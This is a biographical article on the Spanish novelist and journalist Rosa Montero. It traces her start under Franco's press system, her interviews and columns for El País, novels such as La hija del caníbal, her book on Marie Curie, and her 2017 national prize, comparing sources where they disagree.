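# Rosa Montero: Spanish novelist and El País journalist

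## Education and first years in the press, 1951 to 1976

Rosa Montero, born in Madrid in 1951, is a Spanish novelist and journalist who has written for the Madrid daily El País since 1976 and published novels since 1979. Her books have appeared in more than twenty languages, and in 2017 she won the Premio Nacional de las Letras Españolas, the state prize for a writer's whole career. According to barcelona.cat's *Rosa Montero*, readers of speculative fiction know her best for her novels about Bruna Husky, a detective grown in a laboratory. She is still publishing, and Santamarina (2026), in *Rosa Montero*, interviewed her about a new novel, *Un día en la vida de Clarita*.

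Nearly everything on record about Montero's first twenty-five years comes from Montero herself. Her website has a short account of her career, Rosa Montero's *Biography*, and she has also described these years in interviews. The fullest is *Escribir ficción forma parte de mi manera de ser* (Corroto, 2018), which she gave to the magazine Letras Libres more than forty years after the events. Reference works add dates and lists of papers, much of which probably also came from her. Her account is therefore more reliable on how the work felt than on when things happened.

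### Childhood and studies

Montero was born on 3 January in Cuatro Caminos, a district of Madrid, to a bullfighter and a housewife. Her mother had a leaning towards painting, according to Sancho (2026) in *Rosa Montero*, a profile for the state broadcaster RTVE. At five Montero caught tuberculosis, which kept her at home until she was nine, with little to do except read and make up stories. *Rosa Montero*, a short biography from America Reads Spanish, traces her vocation to this period and describes it as a game that became a way of life.

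Some of those stories survive. In UEN Pressbooks' *Transcript* (2023), an interview by two students in a school library, Montero said she wrote her first ones at five, with drawings, about little rats that talked, and never finished them. She knows her age because her mother kept and dated the pages. In a 2022 talk in Mexico she said she started at six, but her mother's dates are better evidence than her memory. Her illness also began when she was five, so it is unclear from the pages whether the confinement or the writing came first.

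After secondary school at the Beatriz Galindo institute in Madrid, Montero entered the university's Faculty of Philosophy and Letters at seventeen, presumably to study psychology, the subject she names on her website. She had panic attacks from the age of sixteen until she was thirty, and thought she was mad. *Escribir*, a report by the University of Guadalajara's press office (Coordinación General de Comunicación Social), covers a talk in which she told a Mexican audience that nobody in those days took you to a psychiatrist, so she studied psychology to find out what was happening to her and dropped out once she understood it. She told Corroto that she had studied for four years. The description of her on barcelona.cat as a psychologist by training is generous, since she did not finish the degree.

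A year after starting university, which would be 1969, she gained a place at the Official School of Journalism, a state institution that Francisco Franco's dictatorship had set up in 1941 to decide who could be a journalist. Sánchez-García, Redondo García and Diez-Gracia, in *La enseñanza del Periodismo en la Escuela Oficial franquista*, pieced together its history from documents and the answers of seventeen former students. Students who passed the course received a diploma that allowed them to join the official Register of journalists, which gave them the right to practise. From 1967 the course lasted four years and ended in an examination with written, oral and practical tests and a short thesis.

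The political side of the training had weakened by the time Montero arrived. Diego Carcedo, who studied at the Madrid School from 1965 to 1969, remembered that most of his classmates opposed the regime and flirted with clandestine parties and unions, though they were careful to stay within official limits. Newsrooms were stricter. Antonio Merino, a student in Barcelona from 1968 to 1972, recalled teachers who were liberal in class but acted as censors at the newspapers where they worked.

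### The press under late Franco

Spanish journalism was a small trade. According to *El papel de las mujeres periodistas españolas durante la Transición* (Camacho Rico, 2010), an undergraduate thesis that relies on the historian Carlos Barrera, Madrid had eighteen dailies when the Civil War began in 1936 and seven after it, and the number hardly changed until the late 1960s. Of the seven, Arriba belonged to the Movement, the regime's single political organisation, and Pueblo to the state-run trade unions. Around 1964, Spanish dailies printed about 71 copies for every thousand inhabitants, compared with 242 in France and 573 in England. Montero explains the low circulation by saying that long dictatorships destroy a country's cultural fabric and that Spaniards had good reason not to love their newspapers.

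Until 1966 a censor read newspapers before publication, and the government also sent them instructions on what to print. The Press Law of that year officially ended both practices. Article 1 recognised freedom of expression, and Article 2 listed its limits: truth and morality, loyalty to the principles of the Movement, public order, national defence, and due respect for institutions and persons when criticising the government. Almost any article could breach one of these limits. Ministry officials also telephoned editors with recommendations and, at times, threats. Three serious offences within a year could bar an editor from the post, so editors had to guess in advance how far they could go.

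Some editors guessed wrong or took the risk. The ministry opened about 1,270 proceedings against newspapers and magazines between 1966 and 1975. Roughly three-quarters rested on Article 2, and half of those, or about 475, ended in a penalty. The government stopped a new Madrid daily, Nivel, after its first issue on 31 December 1969, and closed another, Madrid, in November 1971. Yet by Camacho Rico's account, the press was much freer in 1975 than in 1966, because a few newspapers and magazines kept testing the limits and the rest followed.

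Montero told Corroto that when she looked for work in Madrid, many of the city's few papers told her they did not take women, and that they could say so because it was not illegal. She names no editor or paper, and this is one person's recollection, but it fits the starting point of Camacho Rico's thesis, that journalism opened to women only as the dictatorship gave way to democracy. Even under the dictatorship, though, a limited number of women entered the professions through the regime's schools of journalism and film and the state media, despite an official ideology that assigned women to the home. Montero began her career partly through these institutions.

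### From Alicante to Arriba

Montero first worked in a newsroom at nineteen, on a placement at Información, a daily newspaper in Alicante. She turned nineteen in January 1970, which fits the date on her website for the start of her career but not the 1969 date in the encyclopedia entry *Montero, Rosa 1951-*. This may well have been one of the summer placements that the School guaranteed its students.

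Back in Madrid, she looked for work as a regular freelance contributor (*colaboradora*). After refusals elsewhere, the television magazine TeleRadio was the first to accept her. There she invented a gossip column about forthcoming programmes, although she had no television at home. She wrote it as comedy. She says that humour was how people could be critical under Franco, and that everybody spoke a kind of clandestine language. She describes two countries existing side by side at the time, the real one and an official one that was collapsing on top of it.

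Montero kept taking on more work, perhaps because one column did not pay the rent. At one point she was working for fourteen outlets at once, including the internal bulletin of the butane company and the magazine of the agricultural union. She called some of them "horrendous". She often wrote about subjects she knew nothing about. She grants that the press is in crisis now but denies that it was in better shape then.

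The jokes in TeleRadio got her noticed at Pueblo, which she calls the best and most famous paper of the day. The paper gave her a lowly position in one of its sections. She did not stay long. She says the men there were terrifying chauvinists and the atmosphere was impossible to breathe. America Reads Spanish says she joined Pueblo after university, but by her own account she was still a student then, and her version has the advantage of explaining how she got the job.

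Then Pedro Rodríguez called from Arriba and offered her the centre pages, which carried long reports. Arriba was the Movement's own newspaper, and people could not understand why she went. She says that the work was nicer, and that she has always moved towards what she liked doing. She also insists that its newsroom was by then the reddest in the world. This is obviously an exaggeration, but it is plausible that very young reporters, among them Ladislao Azcona, Malén Aznárez and Luis Otero, spent their days trying to slip things past the people in charge. Judging by Carcedo's memory of his classmates at the School, such a newsroom could have come from there.

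The School and the two papers had other ties. Former students recalled among their Madrid teachers Emilio Romero, editor of Pueblo and before that of Información, and Enrique de Aguinaga, a senior editor at Arriba. Montero credits the jokes for one call and Rodríguez for the other. She does not say the School helped her get either of these first jobs, though its ties to the papers make that seem possible.

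### Did she finish the School?

Rosa Montero's website lists a degree in journalism from the Official School in Madrid. But she told Corroto that the Arriba newsroom was made up of very young people who had come out of the School, "or not, like me". She had probably not graduated when she joined the paper, and may still have been studying or have left the course.

The best evidence that Montero finished her journalism degree is the report from Guadalajara. After quoting her on why she abandoned psychology, the press office's writer adds that she also studied journalism and did complete that degree. The contrast sounds like something she told the audience, but the writer doesn't quote her on it. The encyclopedia entry *Montero, Rosa 1951-* is inconsistent, saying that she "attended" the School in the personal data at the top and calling her "a graduate" of it further down.

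Montero's two statements can both be true. If she started in 1969, a four-year course would have ended in 1973 at the earliest, and the School did not close until December 1975. She gives no date for Arriba, so she could have worked there as a student and received her diploma later, which seems the most likely explanation. The School's graduation records would settle the question, but none of these accounts cites them. Sánchez-García and colleagues report that 1,927 journalists trained at the School, but they name only the former students who answered their questions, and Montero is not among them.

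Officially, journalists needed a diploma to enter the profession. If Montero was writing the centre pages of the Movement's newspaper without one, the requirement did not keep out contributors, at least.

### Theatre, film magazines and the end of the dictatorship

While studying and writing, she worked with independent theatre groups. Universidad Miguel Hernández's *Rosa Montero* (2019), a note for a visit to its journalism students, mentions two groups, Canon and Tábano. According to the encyclopedia entry, she also acted in the 1975 film *Una tarde con amor*.

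The same university note lists three magazines that she did not mention to Corroto: Garbo, Posible and the satirical weekly Hermano Lobo. *Rosa Montero y las mujeres*, an essay by Ventimiglia on Montero's site, adds Mundo Diario. That Barcelona newspaper took its name only in 1974, so if the essay is right, she was still taking on new outlets near the end of the dictatorship. The film magazine Fotogramas helped her career most. Her work there won a prize from the Círculo de Escritores Cinematográficos, an association of film writers, and she says newsrooms knew who she was after that.

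Franco died on 20 November 1975. The Transition, Spain's passage from his dictatorship to democracy, has no agreed start or end date. Camacho Rico counts it from his death to the start of the Socialist government in 1982, and notes that some people think it has not ended. Montero considers the change to have been under way from 1968, when women were entering paid work in large numbers. She calls 1974 and 1975 the "pre-death" of Franco, when bolder left-wing magazines appeared and the authorities fined them and shut them down by the next issue. The Transition added a mass readership for a different sort of newspaper.

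El País first came out on 4 May 1976. Its founders included the publisher José Ortega Spottorno, the businessman Jesús de Polanco and the journalist Juan Luis Cebrián, who became its first editor. Cebrián had worked in the old press, at Pueblo and later at the daily Informaciones, but El País was new and had never published under the dictatorship. It backed democracy from the start. Its circulation was about 116,600 copies in the first year and 138,000 in 1977.

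In 1976, the year she turned twenty-five, Montero published her first book, *España para ti para siempre*, and began contributing to the newly founded El País with an interview for its Sunday supplement. Sources differ slightly on when she stopped writing for other papers. Ventimiglia writes that she worked only for El País from late 1976, while her own website gives the date as 1977. She had recently been writing for many outlets, so the change may have been gradual.

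## Reporter, interviewer and columnist at El País

Montero got into El País because its Sunday supplement had lost its main interview the day before its deadline. Félix Bayón called to ask whether she could find a big one by the next day. She agreed, because as a freelancer she said yes to everything, and called Ana Belén, a singer and actress she had interviewed several times, who happened to be in Madrid. Montero told Corroto that she wrote the piece up and did interviews for the paper from then on.

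Montero is usually said to have started at El País in 1976, but that date may be wrong. *El devenir-animal de Ana Belén, actriz en transición* (Sánchez Martí and Adell Carmona, 2025) cites an interview with the actress that Montero published in the supplement on 6 February 1977. Its headline called Ana Belén the smile of the Communist Party, which was still illegal. Montero, who didn't write the headline, thinks it was "The muse of the left" but isn't sure. The list of awards on her website, *Premios a su obra narrativa y otros galardones profesionales*, gives 1977 as the year of the film-journalism prize that had already made her known in newsrooms, which also points to a 1977 start.

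On the other hand, she remembers being on the far right's lists as a nobody of twenty-five who did interviews, and she turned twenty-six in January 1977. An earlier interview with Ana Belén may exist. The one from February 1977 is the only one with a date, which makes 1977 slightly the better guess. Accounts of her career disagree on two later dates as well:

| | Rosa Montero (her website) | Ventimiglia | *Montero, Rosa 1951-* |
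|---|---|---|---|
| Start at El País | 1977 (exclusively) | late 1976 (exclusively) | 1976 |
| Editor of the Sunday magazine | 1981–82 | 1980–81 | 1981 |
| National Journalism Prize | 1980 | 1980 | 1978 |

### The weekly interviews

From 1977 to 1980 Montero did an interview every week. Her best-known subjects, according to Corroto, include the Iranian revolutionary leader Ayatollah Khomeini, the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, Indira Gandhi of India, the former American president Richard Nixon and the Argentine novelist Julio Cortázar. Corroto doesn't date these interviews, so some may be later than 1980. Montero didn't name a favourite. She said that luckily she had been forgetting them, or she would have no room left on the hard disk.

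When Montero interviews someone, she tries to see a little of their inner life and how they view the world. People wear armour, she says, and an interviewer can try to break it by confrontation or by complicity. She is better at complicity. She thinks of an interview as a small drama between two people, with its own rhythm and emotional heat, and doesn't believe that a perfect one exists. She has sometimes thought an interview was terrible, then listened to it and found it wasn't so bad.

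Montero profiled Rodolfo Martín Villa, the interior minister, in *Martin Villa un ministro de fábula*. The Fundación Juan March in Madrid has a clipping of the profile, with no masthead or date. Montero writes that he was twenty-four in 1958 and forty-four when they met, so they probably met around 1978. By then she was writing only for El País. The Basque separatist group ETA was killing more and more people, and there was talk that Martín Villa might leave the ministry to become secretary general of the governing party, the UCD.

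Montero begins by describing her interviewee's looks at length. His glasses, gestures, voice and even fringe strike her as so indefinite that she wonders whether vagueness is his main characteristic. She then decides that it helps him, because he answers at such length that his listeners lose the thread and give up. She quotes one of his sentences word for word as proof and warns that she will condense the rest. Beneath the vagueness, she sees a small political tank that keeps moving forward without stopping to polish its bodywork.

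Montero's questions are short, and many of them pick up a word he has just used. When he denies having wanted the labour ministry instead of this one, she suggests that he "preferred" it. He denies that too, but admits he had imagined himself there. He says he still has friends at the antipodes of his politics, and she asks in which direction the antipodes lie. He concedes, with one of his few laughs, that they lie to the right. He had made his career in Franco's student and trade union organisations and then helped to dismantle the system. When he says that his wife opposed his political career "from her position as a woman", she asks why he puts it like that. He explains that a woman has to look after the family's security.

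The hardest exchange is about Txiki, an ETA member whom the dictatorship shot near Barcelona in 1975, when Martín Villa was civil governor there. He says the execution had nothing to do with the governor. "But you were the Government's representative," she says. He grants this and moves on to an article he once read about Txiki's family, and she does not press him. She also lists crises he has survived in office, including the murder of labour lawyers in Madrid's Atocha street and the outcry over police violence in the northern towns of Pamplona and Rentería. The published text has no question about any of them, and readers would have learned little from it about how he ran the police.

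Montero's interview with Martín Villa shows what his working day was like. A telephone rings under the desk, and he hears that someone has killed a shopkeeper in Vitoria. He passes the news on by another telephone in a flat voice. Montero then asks why he is still in the job. He answers that leaving in July 1977 would have been excellent for his image, and that he once raised the idea with the prime minister, Adolfo Suárez. He keeps a stone ball that somebody threw at the police. It sits on an ashtray and is labelled "Collected in Bilbao". Later his two small sons come in wearing pyjamas to have their picture taken, just as he hears by telephone of another death. The boys run about, giggling almost silently.

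"Complicity" is therefore a fair word for how Montero behaved during the interview. Her write-up was much less gentle, especially about his looks and way of speaking, though it includes his answer that ambition is not what defines him. She may also have had a private reason to be sharp. The profile names Juan José Rosón among his university friends but doesn't mention her own history with Rosón. In an interview about reading and censorship under Franco, Tena Fernández (2019), in *Rosa Montero*, recorded her story that Rosón, as head of state television, once rang a women's magazine to demand her dismissal. She was twenty-two, and the editor, Josefina Carabias, refused.

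She also interviewed Manuel Fraga, the minister behind the Press Law of 1966, about his record. She had placed him in the wildest part of the right, but came to credit him with some good sense after reading the newspapers of the period. She told Tena Fernández that he was a Jekyll and Hyde, authoritarian and intolerant but also intelligent, and useful in taming the most reactionary Francoists. She still calls his law censorship pure and simple.

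Lists circulated of people the far right planned to shoot after a coup, and Montero says she was on several of them. She thinks this shows how long the lists were, since she was only a young journalist and most of her interviews were not political.

Montero won the Manuel del Arco prize for interviews in 1978 and most likely won the National Journalism Prize, for her reports and literary articles, in 1980. Her website gives the 1980 date, as do Ventimiglia and Tena Fernández, though both may have taken it from her. *Montero, Rosa 1951-* dates both prizes to 1978, but its compilers may have given them the same year by mistake. The ministry's record of the award would settle the date.

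### Editing the Sunday magazine

El País was so successful that its young journalists became famous and fashionable, "like Coca-Cola", in Montero's words. Everybody started talking to her about her work and what she had to do to stay at the top, which she found unbearable.

Juan Luis Cebrián, the paper's editor, then offered Montero the job of editing its Sunday magazine, El País Semanal. She doesn't like editing and calls herself a disaster at organisation, but she gave Corroto two reasons for accepting. As an editor she could stop signing articles, and people would forget her. The job also frightened her, and she thought women would never get anywhere if they always stepped back when offered a post like this.

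It was the worst period of her working life, and she resigned. Two months later she had an operation for an ovarian cyst, which she is sure came from the tension. She doesn't blame Cebrián, who she says was a great editor and gave women a lot of room for the time. All the accounts agree that she was in the job in 1981. The dates on her website, 1981 to 1982, are probably the most reliable, since she ought to know when she resigned, but nobody cites a staff record or a masthead.

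She also got over the wish to disappear. People did not forget her, she says, and she now thinks that is much better.

### A contributor again

After her time at the magazine, Montero went back to writing. El País sent her as a special correspondent to places including India, Australia, the United States and Latin America, though she gives no dates for these trips on her website.

Her formal position is a little confusing. In an interview published in 2018, she told Corroto that she has always been a contributor, but also that she has been one at El País since 1993. Before that she had held at least one staff job, as editor of the magazine. She probably spent some of the years before 1993 on the staff and then went back to freelancing, as she had done at the start. She had got used to the newsroom but prefers to write at home, and at the time of the interview she had not been in the building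 for fifteen years.

Several books collect this work. The title of *Cinco años de País* (1982) is a pun on the paper's name and would fit a start there in 1977. Later collections include *La vida desnuda* (1994), *Entrevistas* (1996) and *Estampas bostonianas y otros viajes* (2002), a book of travel pieces. Her later press prizes, mostly for her career or her columns, include the Madrid Press Association's career award in 2005, an international prize for columnists in 2014 and the University of Málaga's Manuel Alcántara prize in 2017.

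### The columns

Many Spaniards know Montero chiefly as a columnist. Sancho calls her columns in El País Semanal biting and sharp. At the time of Ventimiglia's essay, she wrote regularly for the back page on Tuesdays and the magazine on Sundays. Like Manuel Vicent, Maruja Torres and Francisco Umbral, she belongs to a generation of columnists who treated the column as a personal and rather literary form. They digressed, took care over style and did not pretend to be neutral.

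Some of her pieces are satire. The American magazine World Literature Today published one in English about eminent Malaysian biologists who discover a new species in southern Spain, the Marbella thief. The biologists' nationality is presumably a joke about Operation Malaya, the police investigation into corruption at Marbella's town hall that led to the mayor's arrest in 2006.

Her column *A ver qué hacéis con ello* (Montero, 2024) is closer to her usual manner. The title means roughly "Let's see what you do about it", and the "you" is men. The column came out on 24 November 2024, the day before the international day against violence towards women. She opens with other calamities that are weighing on her, such as the floods in Valencia, the sectarian use people made of them, and the election of "Monster Trump (que no Mister)". She then turns to her main subject, why so many men abuse women.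 The case of Íñigo Errejón, a left-wing politician who had resigned the month before amid accusations of sexual misconduct, prompted the column.

The column sounds like somebody talking at a kitchen table, with puns, insults and an exasperated "what the hell is wrong with them". But Montero addresses it to men she likes, calling them her dears and men of white heart, and reminds them that machismo is their problem. She creates the same complicity with the reader as in her interviews, which lets her be very rude about men in general without losing the ones she wants to persuade. Oliva Medina, in a student thesis on Montero's opinion articles for El País, treats such devices as strategies of persuasion.

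Women's rights are the cause she returns to most clearly. She defends the word "feminist" as historic and beautiful because it recalls the struggle and suffering of many women and men. But she prefers to call herself "antisexist", since sexists have worked to empty the older word of meaning and make it ridiculous. One could object that giving up a word under attack helps the attackers, and her answer seems to be to use both. She told Corroto that you have to be ignorant to say you are for neither feminism nor machismo.

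Montero thinks women can be sexist too. She says they value other women less than they value men, and have less confidence in themselves. She welcomed the wave of public accusations of sexual abuse in 2017, though she accepted that an individual accusation might be false. Her memories have strongly influenced her views. Until May 1975 a married woman in Spain needed her husband's permission to open a bank account, get a passport or take a job, and Montero says this turned a whole generation against marriage. She remembers the clandestine left-wing political parties as sexist too.

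The evidence for her other causes is less direct. Montero's website lists awards from a human rights association (1989), a veterinary association (2001), the national federation of LGBT groups (2013) and a federation of people with mental illness and their families (2014). The veterinary prize was for animals in the arts and culture. Montero, a bullfighter's daughter, likes to point out that barely 30% of Spaniards approve of bullfighting and that the number is falling.

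Montero has discussed abuse of power in recent interviews about her latest novel. She told Santamarina that life is harsh and that people suffer a great deal from riffraff who have power and abuse it. In *Rosa Montero*, Planas (2026) quoted her as saying, in a conversation about bullying at work and abuses by companies, that 2% of people and 4% of politicians and chief executives are psychopaths.

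Montero has also defended the newspaper against criticism. Corroto told her that even former readers now criticised El País, and that the journalist Soledad Gallego-Díaz had said it was never left-wing. Montero replied that she had heard criticism of the paper since its first issue, because Spain is a country of fault-finders. She asked what being left-wing meant, and said that if it meant supporting Nicolás Maduro, who was then Venezuela's president, she found that fascist. She said El País had done a great deal to establish democratic values and basic things such as divorce and abortion, which were hard to win at the time. But she conceded that the paper had been freer in its very first years, when it had no power, and said that everyone who has power tends to become more conservative.

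## The novels, the books about real lives and the prizes

Montero's first novel, *Crónica del desamor* ("Chronicle of heartbreak"), came out in 1979 and opened the publisher Debate's fiction list. Debate had paid her 25,000 pesetas for a book of feminist interviews about women in the Transition, and she quickly spent the money. But she was already interviewing someone every week for El País and couldn't face doing more. She told Corroto that she offered Debate "a kind of journalistic fiction" on the same subject instead.

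*Crónica del desamor* went through 37 or 38 printings. Montero got so tired of hearing about it that she withdrew it, and she counts *La función Delta* (1981) as her real first novel. She says *Crónica* was not a "novel novel" or the book she wanted to write. But readers kept asking for it, and after thirty years she decided it no longer belonged to her and let it go back into print. She grants that its success gave her courage. She also says the heartbreak of the title was partly political, the disenchantment of a country that knew nothing about democracy and had to grow up.

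Her reasons for disowning the book fit her view of how novels arise. Corroto read her a remark from an old interview, that in journalism she writes what she knows and in novels what she doesn't know. Montero corrected the second part to "what I don't know that I know", a phrase she said she had written twenty thousand times. In her view, a journalist finds things out, digests them and puts them in context, while a novel comes from the unconscious, as dreams do, and is better the less the conscious self interferes. She likes the Peruvian writer Julio Ramón Ribeyro's saying that a mature novel requires the death of its author. She also believes that stories choose their writers.

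*Crónica* fails this test because a publisher chose the subject. But one of Montero's most studied later books also began as a commission, and she has not disowned that one. Her theory probably describes how writing feels when it goes well, and is less useful for predicting which books will be good.

Montero refuses to write novels with a message. Coppola (2022), in *Tras los pasos de Marie Curie*, cites her remark that she is a feminist as a citizen but hates "utilitarian literature", including feminist, ecologist and pacifist novels. When *La carne* came out in 2016, a man on a morning television programme praised her for daring to tackle the taboo of sex for women of sixty. It had not occurred to her that the novel was about that. She says she always writes about the passage of time and death, and was already doing so in *Crónica*, in her twenties.

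### La hija del caníbal

*La hija del caníbal* ("The Cannibal's Daughter", 1997) is a detective story with incompetent detectives. Lucía and Ramón, married for ten dull years, are about to fly to Vienna for New Year when Ramón vanishes at the airport, apparently kidnapped. According to Bookbot's summary, Lucía is not content to leave the case to the police. She investigates with Adrián, a strange young man half her age, and Félix Roble, an old anarchist also known as Fortuna. She eventually uncovers a criminal network and learns that Ramón was not kidnapped.

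Torres Rivas, in *Parodia y novela policiaca en La hija del caníbal de Rosa Montero*, shows how Montero parodies crime fiction. She replaces the genre's cold, hard investigator with Félix, who is eighty and going deaf. He drives a Renault 5 hand-painted bright yellow, lets go of the wheel when he talks and never looks in the mirror. When a captive asks, "Do you want him to kill us?", Félix hears "I want you to kill them" and kicks him in the ribs, then apologises afterwards.

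Montero treats the love story the same way. Lucía wants to seduce Adrián and can remember only one suitable literary precedent, a scene in Lawrence Durrell's *Alexandria Quartet* where an older woman offers to clean something from a young man's mouth. Adrián has a crumb on his chin, but when she reaches for it, he sits up and her finger goes into his eye.

Félix was a bullfighter and a gunman for Buenaventura Durruti, the anarchist leader who died in the Civil War, and he has kept his past secret. Torres Rivas doesn't think the chapters that recount his memories are very ambitious as history. They matter because of Lucía, who at forty-one needs to hear somebody else's whole life before she can let go of the "imaginary parents" she has carried around since childhood. The comedy gives the reader time to grow fond of Félix before he turns serious.

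Lucía is an unreliable narrator. She admits that she makes things up and then believes them, and she goes back to correct her own account. She says she is writing the book to find out who she is, because identity is only the story people tell about themselves. Another character is a novelist called Rosa Montero, a black woman from the former Spanish Guinea. She is a know-all who can be bossy and shrill, but people go quiet and listen when she talks. At the end Lucía asks how the reader can be sure that she isn't Rosa Montero and hasn't invented everyone else. She then denies it, saying that she isn't Guinean and did not write the book in Bubi, a language of that country.

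Torres Rivas considers the parody more accomplished than in Montero's earlier novels, where its main target was the way men talk about women. Cubillo reads the book as a novel of formation, though the protagonist of such novels is usually much younger. Bonatto (2012), in *Los registros de la violencia en La hija del caníbal*, studies the novel's violence and its use of crime fiction, and elsewhere places it in a marginal current of anti-Franco fiction by women. If this comic thriller holds together, it is because Lucía and Félix both have to put their pasts into words.

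The novel won the Premio Primavera, a prize run by its publisher, Espasa Calpe. Rosa Montero's website also lists an award from Chile's critics' circle in the same year. That award is better evidence of what independent readers thought, because a publisher's prize is partly an investment. The Mexican director Antonio Serrano filmed the story in 2003, with Cecilia Roth as Lucía, and moved it to Mexico City. The film's English title is *Lucía, Lucía*.

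### Invented selves

Montero took the joke about her own name much further in *La loca de la casa* (2003). The title, "The madwoman of the house", is an old phrase for the imagination. The book is partly an essay on writing and partly an unreliable memoir, in which she gives three conflicting accounts of an affair with a film actor. It won the Qué Leer prize in Spain and, in 2004, Italy's Grinzane Cavour prize for a foreign book.

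Books like this, in which a character with the author's name lives a partly invented life, are called autofiction. Montero told Corroto that she has written it and likes it, and that the self in it is imaginary. She attributes the genre to the loss of certainties in the twentieth century. Freud described the unconscious, Einstein showed that time and space are relative, and people learned that memory is largely invention, until even the "I" no longer seemed certain. But she also thinks autofiction has become a fashionable and rather tired device, and she fears it is a sign that writers are running out of imagination.

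Her next novel, *Historia del rey transparente* (2005), follows a twelfth-century peasant girl who puts on a dead knight's armour to protect herself. Montero calls it an alternative history and says it makes no difference to her whether her characters live in the twelfth century or the twenty-second. The novel won her the Qué Leer prize again.

### La ridícula idea de no volver a verte

Montero's partner, the journalist Pablo Lizcano, died of cancer on 3 May 2009. Later, when she was stuck halfway through a novel, Elena Ramírez, an editor at Seix Barral, emailed to ask her for a prologue to the diary that the physicist and chemist Marie Curie kept after a horse-drawn carriage killed her husband, Pierre, in Paris in April 1906. The diary covers twelve months in about twenty pages. Montero abandoned the novel, read the biographies of Curie and wrote a book instead, *La ridícula idea de no volver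 a verte* ("The ridiculous idea of never seeing you again"), which Seix Barral published in February 2013 with the diary as an appendix.

The title comes from an entry in which Curie tells her dead husband that she sometimes has "the ridiculous idea" that it is all an illusion and he will come back. Mannino (2025) points out in *Dos vidas en un diario* that Curie finds it absurd to hope for Pierre's return, whereas Montero finds it absurd that Pablo will never return. Montero remembers that for weeks she caught herself thinking it was time he stopped fooling about and came home.

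The book links the two bereavements most closely in a passage about clothes. Curie wrote that she and her sister burned what Pierre had been wearing, and that she kissed what was left of him. Montero took this for a metaphor until the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin advised her to compare it with the account by Curie's daughter Ève. In Ève's account, Curie hid the clothes in a wardrobe for two months, with blood and brain tissue still on them. As she cut them up and threw them into the fire, she started kissing the remains, and her sister had to take over.

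Montero writes that she never went that far. She wanted to behave well in her mourning, so she got rid of Pablo's clothes at once and sent for an upholsterer to re-cover his favourite armchair. When the man arrived, she sat down in the chair in despair, because the cloth still had Pablo's sweat on it, but she didn't have the courage to tell the upholsterer she had changed her mind. The chair now has a cheerful striped cover, and she has never used it again.

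The book is at its best here because she doesn't need to explain the likeness. Elsewhere she tries harder to establish one. She notices in a photograph that Curie's ring finger is longer than her index finger, reports research linking this to testosterone in the womb, and prints a picture of her own hand, which has the same proportions. She is delighted to have something in common with Curie. Mannino takes the hands seriously as a step in Montero's identification with Curie, but the link is weak, since a great many women have hands like that.

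The fourteen chapters cover more than grief. Some follow Curie's work, such as the three years she spent stirring vats of boiling ore in a wretched shed, where ten tonnes of pitchblende yielded a tenth of a gram of radium chloride. Others discuss oddness, ambition or what daughters owe their fathers, themes Montero marks with hashtags such as #Raros and #HonrarAlPadre. In *Spotkanie dwóch kobiet*, Kolankowska calls the book an experiment in joining journalism and literature. Coppola goes further and finds it unclassifiable, though she thinks Curie's life and science hold it together.

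The science has also drawn the clearest objection. Members of a reading club at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, agreed that the book mixes biography, autobiography and essay, but found its treatment of scientific subjects superficial. That criticism is fair, at least of the digressions. Montero cites a Hungarian study of 328 people that linked a gene variant to creativity, and suggests the variant might explain geniuses, but findings that link single genes to complex traits have often failed to hold up in later studies. The book vividly describes Curie's labour in isolating radium but explains less of the chemistry.

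Mannino argues that by writing the book Montero healed her grief through Curie's, and supports this with theories about storytelling and trauma. Montero says that the diary probably saved Curie from destruction, but she also writes that literature can only circle the hole and, with luck, catch a glimpse inside. The book shows that she found a way to talk about Pablo's death, which she had avoided doing directly in her novels, but it can't prove whether she grieved less afterwards.

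Spanish reviewers liked the book. Coppola quotes Tereixa Constenla, who called it strange, hybrid and "captivating like the eyes of a cobra", and compared it to a magic box full of memories, photographs and confessions. The praise appeared in El País, where Montero has worked for most of her life, so it would be more convincing from another paper. The book won the Madrid critics' prize in 2014 and, although it is hardly a novel, a French library's prize for foreign novels in 2016.

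### El peligro de estar cuerda and Clarita

Montero returned to real lives in *El peligro de estar cuerda* (2022), a book about creativity and mental disturbance. She writes about Virginia Woolf, Sylvia Plath, Emily Dickinson and others, and about her own panic attacks, which she compares to slipping in the bathroom and breaking your back. Europa Editions published Lindsey Ford's translation, *The Danger to Be Sane*, in May 2026 and describes it as Montero's first work of non-fiction in English.

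Montero has several explanations for why writers write. Publishers Weekly, in *The Danger to Be Sane*, highlights her idea that writers are unusually aware of having more than one self, which would explain their pseudonyms. Winters (2026), in *The Danger To Be Sane*, mentions two more, childhood trauma and a high level of natural energy. In the New York Times review *How Do Great Authors Transform Suffering Into Art?*, Ciuraru (2026) called the book brilliant and Montero "an eccentric and delightful tour guide". She admired Montero for being compassionate, avoiding diagnoses of the dead and refusing to glamorize suffering.

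These are good reasons to enjoy the book but weaker evidence for its theory. Woolf and Plath are famous partly for how they suffered, so focusing on writers like them will make the link between art and madness look stronger than it is. It would also help to know how many people with terrible childhoods never write anything. Ciuraru seems untroubled by this, perhaps because she thinks Montero doesn't settle on a single explanation.

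*Un día en la vida de Clarita* ("A day in the life of Clarita"), published in September 2026, is a 144-page novel. Clarita is a 65-year-old bank clerk who keeps a rigid routine and whose colleagues have bullied her for years. On her last day before retirement, she can't decide whether a farewell party with them would be worse than no party at all. Then she gets caught up in an adventure. The story covers little more than half a day.

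Montero told Guillermo Arenas (2026), of the book site Librotea, that she was seven chapters into a fantasy trilogy when Clarita arrived and forced her to write. For the first time in her career, she wrote a novel without knowing where it was going, and she thought she might not be able to finish it. This suggests that she planned her earlier books to some extent, however much they owed to the unconscious.

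Montero thinks the character came to her because she is so frightened about the state of the world that she no longer watches the evening news. She needed a story in which somebody gets up again after being almost destroyed. An interviewer for the news site Infobae enjoyed the book but asked whether someone like Clarita could do all this in real life. Montero replied that she believed in Clarita, and that Pinocchio is believable although there are no wooden boys. By November the book was among the bestsellers.

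### The 2017 prize and later honours

In 2017 Montero won the Premio Nacional de las Letras Españolas, which goes to a Spanish author for a whole body of literary work in any of the languages of Spain. The short official notice in the state gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), gives no reason for the choice (*Orden ECD/1253/2017, de 11 de diciembre*, 2017). The prize was worth 40,000 euros in the calls for 2016 (BOE, 2016) and 2018 (BOE, 2018), so she almost certainly received the same amount.

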